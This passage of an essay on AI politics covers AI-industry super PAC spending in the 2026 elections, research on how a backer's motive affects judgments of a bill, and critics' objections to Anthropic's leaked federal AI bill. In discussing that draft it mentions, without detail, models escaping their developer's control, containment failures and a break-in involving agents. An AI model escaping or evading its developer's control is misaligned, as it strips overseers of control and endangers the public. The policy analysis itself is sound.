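Bores lost on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher planned to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future therefore did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, if that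 was its aim.

Money does not explain the result well. AI-focused committees spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, but he still lost. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But little-known candidates often gain support during a campaign, and Bores also had $19 million in favorable spending.

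Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, thought the spending was really aimed at other politicians. In his account, Leading the Future wanted to show them that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target, while Public First wanted to show that it would defend anyone who did. Lasher's support for the RAISE Act matters less on this view, because Bores had led the fight. But a legislator could also conclude that sponsoring a safety bill brings national fame and $19 million in help.

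### The November results

Leading the Future grew much more cautious after the primaries. It had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and ended up spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent far more on contested primaries, and 42% of the $50.7 million they put into primaries went to the Bores race.

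That race also distorts the party totals. White calculates that AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans, but more than half of the Democratic figure appears to come from the fight between two groups of donors over Bores. Without that race, somewhat more of the money would have benefited Republicans than Democrats.

The largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The next table shows White's results for some of the other competitive races.

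| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from the same group for Susan Collins (Republican) | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation | Democrat |
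| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 from another pro-regulation committee for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary | Democrat |

Democrats won all of these races, regardless of which side of the AI dispute had spent the money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits voters' anger about data centers for Democratic victories, but the party won control of both chambers for many reasons. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but that claim is hard to reconcile with Public First's own loss in Alabama. A national swing toward Democrats explains the results in the table better than either network's spending does.

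Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October, before the vote, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The unspent money could still be useful to the network, because the prospect of spending can frighten legislators.

These totals leave out state races, where the companies themselves were more active. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state races, mostly from Meta and Google, and Meta's super PACs were reportedly prepared to spend a total of $65 million. Every American law on frontier safety so far has come from a state legislature, so money spent on state races might affect safety rules more than a larger sum spent on congressional races.

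### Why win rates say little

Both networks had strong records by early July. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were in races still undecided. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. But Kovacevich pointed out that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who nearly always win.

Fairshake, the crypto network, advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but most of its wins came from backing favorites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it backed a favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, for a total of 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%. If Fairshake had chosen sides in the competitive races by flipping a coin, it would have expected to win nine of them, for an overall success rate of 90%.

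Counting only competitive races is better but still does not isolate the effect of money, because donors choose candidates partly for looking strong, and a large contribution to one side can bring in money for the other. A proper estimate would compare similar candidates who did and did not receive help, which is difficult when each network supports a few dozen people and one race accounts for a third of the spending.

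White thinks networks also spend money on sure winners to buy or reward loyalty. A member of Congress in a safe seat may vote on AI bills for decades and will probably remember who helped. But donors can't count on that loyalty. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Donalds then proposed federal rules for data centers and signaled support for a state AI bill of rights. Public First ran ads for him too, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

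### Bills that nobody sponsors

The most important effect of election money could be to discourage legislators from introducing bills. This would leave no vote to count and probably no document, so a lack of evidence is a poor guide to how often it happens.

The limited evidence does not point to widespread fear among legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him. He made the super PACs' money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. In Congress, three serious frontier AI bills were under discussion by December. However, these examples include only legislators who were not deterred. Only one sponsor of the federal bills was a Republican, which could reflect fear of Leading the Future but could as easily reflect loyalty to Trump or ordinary dislike of regulation.

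The threat may also be weaker than it was in 2024. Crypto committees spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. White argues that lawmakers now have less reason to fear such funds. Safety advocates also have a large fund, and attacks seem to help them raise money. Public First Action collected $20 million in the ten days around the New York primary, and its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. Guardrails Alliance, which entered the race late, has support from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

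Election spending can also draw attention to an issue. Bores said the campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had an interest in describing his defeat this way, but the fight did turn a local primary into national news. The ads probably drew less attention to AI, since so many of them never mentioned it. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. News about data centers, jobs and powerful new models could have caused that rise even without the super PACs' spending.

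## How beliefs about motive change the debate over details

Legislators can discount a company's endorsement of a bill, as viewers can discount a campaign advertisement when they know who paid for it. How much legislators should discount the endorsement depends on what the company stands to gain or lose.

### When a motive is evidence

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models advice from someone who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a different result. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it. In the model, the adviser can still give useful advice, but it has to be vague, and it gets vaguer as the two sides' interests move apart.

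Suppose the best rule lies somewhere on a scale from 0 (very strict) to 1 (very lax), and a legislator thinks every point is equally likely to be the best one. A developer knows the best point but always wants a rule 0.1 laxer. If the legislator believed whatever number the developer gave, the developer would add 0.1 to the true one. A legislator who expected this would subtract 0.1, the developer would exaggerate more, and soon the legislator could learn nothing from the numbers.

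The developer can still credibly give one of two broad answers. It says "strict" when the best point is below 0.3, and the legislator chooses 0.15, the middle of that range. Otherwise it says "lax" and the legislator chooses 0.65. If the best point is exactly 0.3, the developer wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by lying. "Strict" is more informative because it narrows the possibilities to 30% of the scale, while "lax" leaves 70%. If the developer wanted a rule 0.25 or more too lax, the legislator would learn nothing from either answer.

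In the model, the legislator knows how far the developer's interests differ from the public's, but in AI policy, people usually argue about how large that difference is.

Voters sometimes have an easier case. In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated insurance measures, rival proposals backed by insurers, trial lawyers and consumer activists. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 Los Angeles County voters as they left the polls, and published the results in 1994 as *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias*. He asked how they had voted, what they knew about the measures, and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry wanted. Voters who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters, while those who knew neither the details nor the industry's position did not.

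This kind of survey cannot prove that knowing the industry's position caused the votes, and people who vote like well-informed voters do not necessarily vote wisely. The shortcut worked because insurers had a clear interest that most drivers did not share. Someone who hears that "the AI industry" opposes a bill learns less, since developers often disagree with one another and with their trade associations.

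A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a company stands to gain or lose from a proposed rule. A legislator thinks the rule is equally likely to be good or bad, then learns whether the company endorses it.

| | Firm that profits from the rule | Firm that loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good rules it endorses | 90% | 30% |
| Share of bad rules it endorses | 80% | 5% |
| Chance the rule is good if the firm endorses it | 53% | 86% |
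| Chance the rule is good if the firm does not | 33% | 42% |

Out of 100 good rules and 100 bad ones, the firm that profits endorses 90 of the good rules and 80 of the bad ones, so 53% of the rules it endorses are good. The firm that loses endorses 30 of the good rules and 5 of the bad ones, so 86% of the rules it endorses are good.

A firm's endorsement of a rule it would profit from is very weak evidence that the rule is good. It counts against the rule only if the firm is more likely to endorse bad rules than good ones. That can happen when the firm profits from a defect in the rule, such as a loophole or a barrier to competitors, but a critic then needs to identify the defect. A refusal to endorse is stronger evidence when it comes from a firm that would profit from the rule than from one that would lose, because everyone expects the losing firm to refuse.

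Many arguments about Anthropic are in effect disputes over its motives. Endorsing SB 53 was a small sacrifice for the company, because the law mostly required what it already did.

### What motive cannot settle

Endorsements are most useful to people who have not read the bill. A clause that lets auditors certify themselves does so no matter who wrote it. One way to test whether an objection is about the text is to imagine that the other side wrote the clause and see if the objection is just as strong.

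Motive still matters when only the company knows the facts. When a developer tells a committee that it cannot investigate an incident within 72 hours, legislators may have no way to check, so they have to judge how far to trust the developer. Motive also matters when wording is ambiguous, because the company's lawyers will later argue for the reading that suits the company. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project interpreted OpenAI's own safety framework differently.

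### Experiments on sources and motives

Experiments on other political subjects show that people often judge a proposal by who supports it. For *Party over Policy*, published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare program. Without information about the parties, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. When students learned which party backed a program, they largely followed their party, even if the program contradicted their ideology. They denied that their party's position had influenced them but thought it would influence other people.

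The political scientist John Bullock got a less discouraging result in his 2011 paper *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*. People who received a fair amount of detail about a policy responded to that detail at least as much as to the parties' positions. This matters for AI bills because most voters hear very little about what is in them.

People also react against proposals from an adversary. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for large cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of pedestrians thought it was even-handed or favored the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of this difference is sensible, because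 Gorbachev would hardly have offered a plan that hurt his own country, but the pedestrians could read the plan's terms, which were the same in every case.

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Ralph Barnes and colleagues, 2018) directly tested how suspected motives affect belief. Participants read scientific claims, each followed by criticism of either the evidence or the scientist. An alleged conflict of interest reduced belief in a claim about as much as an attack on the evidence did. Beliefs about motive can also help a speaker. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found in 1978 that a speech against a polluting company persuaded people more when they had expected the speaker to side with business.

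No experiment on AI legislation seems to have kept a bill's text the same and changed only the supposed motive of its backers. The closest evidence is a poll on SB 1047 that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, in which the supporters' side did slightly worse when the question named prominent people on each side. That question also differed from the others in other ways, so the names may not explain the drop.

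Justin Bullock and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI companies were less supportive of restrictions. This fits earlier studies they cite on energy and the environment, in which people who distrusted business tended to support regulating it. Distrust of AI companies could therefore help a bill if the public sees it as restraining them, and hurt the same bill if the public sees it as the companies' own idea.

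### Accusations on every side

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for safety problems, and the bill's opponents said he stood to profit from the testing it would require. Hendrycks gave up his stake, which Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, valued at about $20 million. He kept campaigning for the bill, so money is a poor explanation for his support.

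This was an unusually costly signal, but it did not make the bill better or worse. A reader worried about self-dealing could have checked who would qualify as an auditor and whether the bill prevented conflicts of interest.

Supporters of the bill made similar accusations. Fei-Fei Li had argued in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, and members of Congress cited her article. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a complaint that neither the article nor the politicians mentioned Li's own AI startup, a billion-dollar company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Readers deserved to know about the startup. But whether developers would have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded depended on the wording of the shutdown clause, not on Li's investors, and legislators rewrote that clause that summer.

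The same blog offers several explanations for Nancy Pelosi's opposition, including donors in the technology industry and a political rivalry with Scott Wiener, and describes some of them as conspiratorial. It also suggests that Newsom was repaying Ron Conway, an investor who had helped him survive the 2021 recall election, but says Conway's own reasons for opposing the bill are unclear. Because a politician's opposition to the bill could fit so many motives, it is weak evidence for any one of them.

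*Politico*'s 2023 report on congressional fellows led to a broader accusation that a billionaire's foundation was steering Congress to focus on extinction risk and toward licensing rules that would help companies it had ties to. The foundation, Coefficient Giving, did have ties to AI companies. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, answered that donors do not choose or direct its fellows.

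Both accounts can be accurate. A donor can pay for a program because its fellows are likely to share the donor's concerns, without giving them instructions. The funding is a good reason to publish who pays for congressional staff, particularly because their advice to a legislator is usually private, but it is not a reason to think that a clause a fellow worked on will fail.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, including SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and that startups were among its most important customers.

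The accusation soon appeared in a draft presidential order. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a passage that blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for inciting laws in California and Colorado. Warnings of catastrophe are an unlikely explanation for Colorado's law, which concerned algorithmic bias. The draft also called SB 53 "complex and burdensome," but the quoted passages don't name any duty the law would impose on a startup.

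Sacks's claim about what Anthropic had done has held up better than his claim about why. In early December 2026, Amodei published a long account of his lobbying. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, describes it in detail. He said he had personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047, discussed them with the bill's sponsors, written most of Anthropic's letter requesting amendments, and telephoned the governor. After SB 53 became law, the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Amodei also believed Anthropic had played a key role in passing the Illinois law.

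Anthropic had therefore worked harder for state regulation than its public letters suggested, though much of this work came after Sacks's accusation. The account does not show that the company wanted to damage startups, and the laws it helped pass mostly exempt them.

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, to find out whether Musk was funding or coordinating them. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI said this raised fair questions about who was behind the group. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that Musk had not funded it, and objected that OpenAI had also demanded the group's private communications about SB 53.

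Encode's financial records could have shown whether Musk funded it, so it was strange for OpenAI to seek the answer in Encode's messages about SB 53, a state bill. Even a large donation from Musk would not have changed what the bill required. Answering a subpoena is also expensive for a small organization, so an investigation of motives can discourage critics regardless of what it finds. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

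Investors who say they speak for startups have a conflict of interest too. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many small companies, but it has also invested in xAI and Mistral, which train large models. Startups did not all agree with the firm about SB 1047. Y Combinator organized a letter from founders against the bill, while the Senate committee's list of supporters included many small AI companies. An estimate of what a particular clause would cost a company with 20 employees would help legislators more than either side's claim to represent such companies.

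People sometimes revise these judgments. Some on the left had thought that safety advocates exaggerated AI's dangers to help companies advertise it. Astral Codex Ten found socialist magazines' coverage of SB 1047 surprisingly fair, and attributed this partly to advocates having shown they would fight large technology companies. But Ball, a critic of the alliance, wrote that many of the bill's supporters simply liked anything that "hurts AI".

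### Anthropic's leaked draft

Critics objected strongly to both the text of the federal bill that *Politico* published in October 2026 and the motives behind it, which makes the bill a good test of whether people can keep the two apart. Gold reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that Anthropic, long seen as the company promoting safety, was on the defensive.

The 37-page draft was marked "privileged and confidential" and showed a last edit on 29 September. It was plainly unfinished, with an empty findings section, penalties in brackets or left blank, and three candidate titles. Anthropic's name did not appear in it, so Rijo (2026) treated the authorship as unconfirmed in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

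Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, acknowledged the draft bill in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the company had translated its published policy framework into legislative language and shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. He added that the text did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law.

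Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill shows what it is asking for, and people will bargain from there. This argument holds whatever Anthropic intended. Congress already had the FRONTIER Act, which was stronger in important respects. A weaker bill from the developer with the best reputation for safety could make the FRONTIER Act look extreme.

### Who audits the auditors

Outside evaluators would have graded each covered model every 180 days, about twice as often as Illinois requires. They would have registered with the Commerce Department but certified themselves, so Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by being lenient. Hashim adds that the department could not have set standards for evaluators, or for what counts as a safe model, however much the technology changed.

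These objections would be just as strong if a consumer group had written the clause. A developer could look for a lenient auditor, and the department would have had little power to stop it. More frequent audits would not help much if the auditors asked easy questions.

Some readers inferred from the clause that Anthropic wanted lenient auditors for itself, but the clause could also reflect distrust of the Commerce Department or an unfinished draft. Anthropic had supported the Illinois audit law a few months earlier, which is some evidence that it was not trying to avoid audits.

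Cimino responded that Anthropic would make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. That would allow Illinois, for example, to demand more of those evaluators. But in the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino did not propose giving the federal regulator the same power.

### Going to court to stop a model

The draft would have let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc, the danger also had to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have taken its case to one federal court in Washington, which could have suspended the model for an initial 45 days. The court would not have had to defer to the evaluators.

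Calvin raised the most damaging objection to the text, which was that it required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. A judge might have considered the second harm anyway, since the danger was the reason for the case. But a company's lawyers could have argued that Congress left it out deliberately.

The clause would also have worked badly with the one on auditors, which required an evaluator to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator, whom the developer chose, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator missed the danger, the department would have struggled to prove to a judge that it existed.

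Cimino defended the damage threshold by pointing out that it came from California law. But in California the threshold mainly defines the risks that a developer must plan for and disclose, while here it would have determined when the government could act. A threshold that works well for planning can be much too high for an emergency. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and the department might have struggled to show that the agents were about to cause $1 billion in damage. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

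He conceded less on the court itself. He said Anthropic wanted judges to act quickly, as they can when a workplace or a chemical is dangerous, but that the government could abuse a power to halt models. He added that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz thought the comparison with workplaces and chemicals failed because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to reverse. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterward. He noted that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer can respond.

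Hashim saw the clause as a company's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. The inference is plausible, since the administration's export controls had led Anthropic to shut down its Fable and Mythos models that summer. But Anthropic could also have learned something true about government power from the experience. Libertarians with no stake in the company had criticized the same episode, and Mowshowitz himself called the government's methods terrible and wanted a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court.

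One disagreement was about the draft's wording. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino said that the court procedure did not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. Both can be right only if the draft makes an exception for those powers or export controls don't count as suspending a model. A lawyer can settle this by reading the clauses together, without judging whether Cimino was sincere.

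### Which state laws would survive

Anthropic's draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, much as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done. It would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. One important difference, Hashim found, is that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder than it is under existing law.

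Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The draft is hard to defend by Anthropic's own criteria, because its federal standard was weaker than the FRONTIER Act's on auditors and on blocking models, and only a new act of Congress could have strengthened it. Mowshowitz also made this objection, which does not depend on any view of Anthropic's motives.

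Critics who had a theory thought Anthropic hoped to escape the stricter state laws that were coming. Amodei's account of lobbying for such laws in five states is evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, because a company might promote strong state laws partly to get Congress to pass a single national one. Cimino's explanation was that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill unless it limited regulation at some level. If so, the clause was a concession to them, and Anthropic had offered it before anyone had publicly agreed to anything in return.

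Anthropic also conceded the most on this point. Within days of a spokesperson defending the draft, Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption language so that states could also regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models.

Amodei went further in December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always talked sensibly about legislation and that people should now judge them by what they did. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes. He said the company should not have packaged the language to look like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. He also said he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress.

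This answer makes a deliberate plot less likely, at least on Amodei's part, but it raises a different problem, because congressional offices could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive had not looked at the company's confidential 37-page bill.

### What suspicion finds and what it costs

Distrust made people read an unfinished draft very closely. Within about three days, critics had noticed that half of the judge's balancing test was missing, that the draft included no power to set standards for auditors, and that it limited state courts. Anthropic promised changes in response.

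Readers may read a text less carefully when it comes from someone they trust. Several safety advocates praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act, although it would have allowed a higher chance of disaster from a more useful model. If Anthropic had proposed the same rule, its critics would probably have called it a loophole for the most profitable models.

Suspicion can also cause people to discard good clauses. Hashim thought the leaked draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in how it handled developers' security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research. The draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations was a tenth of California's, so it could have covered more models, although a $500 million revenue test would have limited the main duties to large companies. Another sponsor could copy any of these provisions without trusting Anthropic, but may not want to defend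 language from a bill that made safety advocates so angry.

Once people distrust a company, they can read its amendments as tricks. After Amodei described his work on SB 1047, one commenter accused him of trying to control who may develop AI. The amendments Anthropic requested in 2024 fit this accusation poorly, since they included dropping the proposed regulator and exempting small companies that fine-tune models. Safety advocates had better grounds for complaint, because the same amendments limited the state's power to act before a disaster.

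How opponents respond to one compromise affects whether supporters will offer another. Wiener accepted many amendments to SB 1047, and most of its opponents fought it anyway. Astral Codex Ten describes supporters who concluded that the industry had rejected the mildest bill it would ever see, and who talked about joining unions and other critics of AI behind a much broader one. Ball urged them instead to split the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. California passed both a year later in SB 53, so his advice was good, but following it required supporters to negotiate with opponents whose motives they had spent months attacking.

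Companies that are open about their lobbying can also draw criticism for it. Amodei's December post received nearly 1.9 million views, and many of the replies demanded to know why the head of a private company was designing American law. That is a fair question to ask any lobbyist. But most companies never publish an account like his of which clauses they drafted and which governors they called, and the response to his post gave them little reason to do so.
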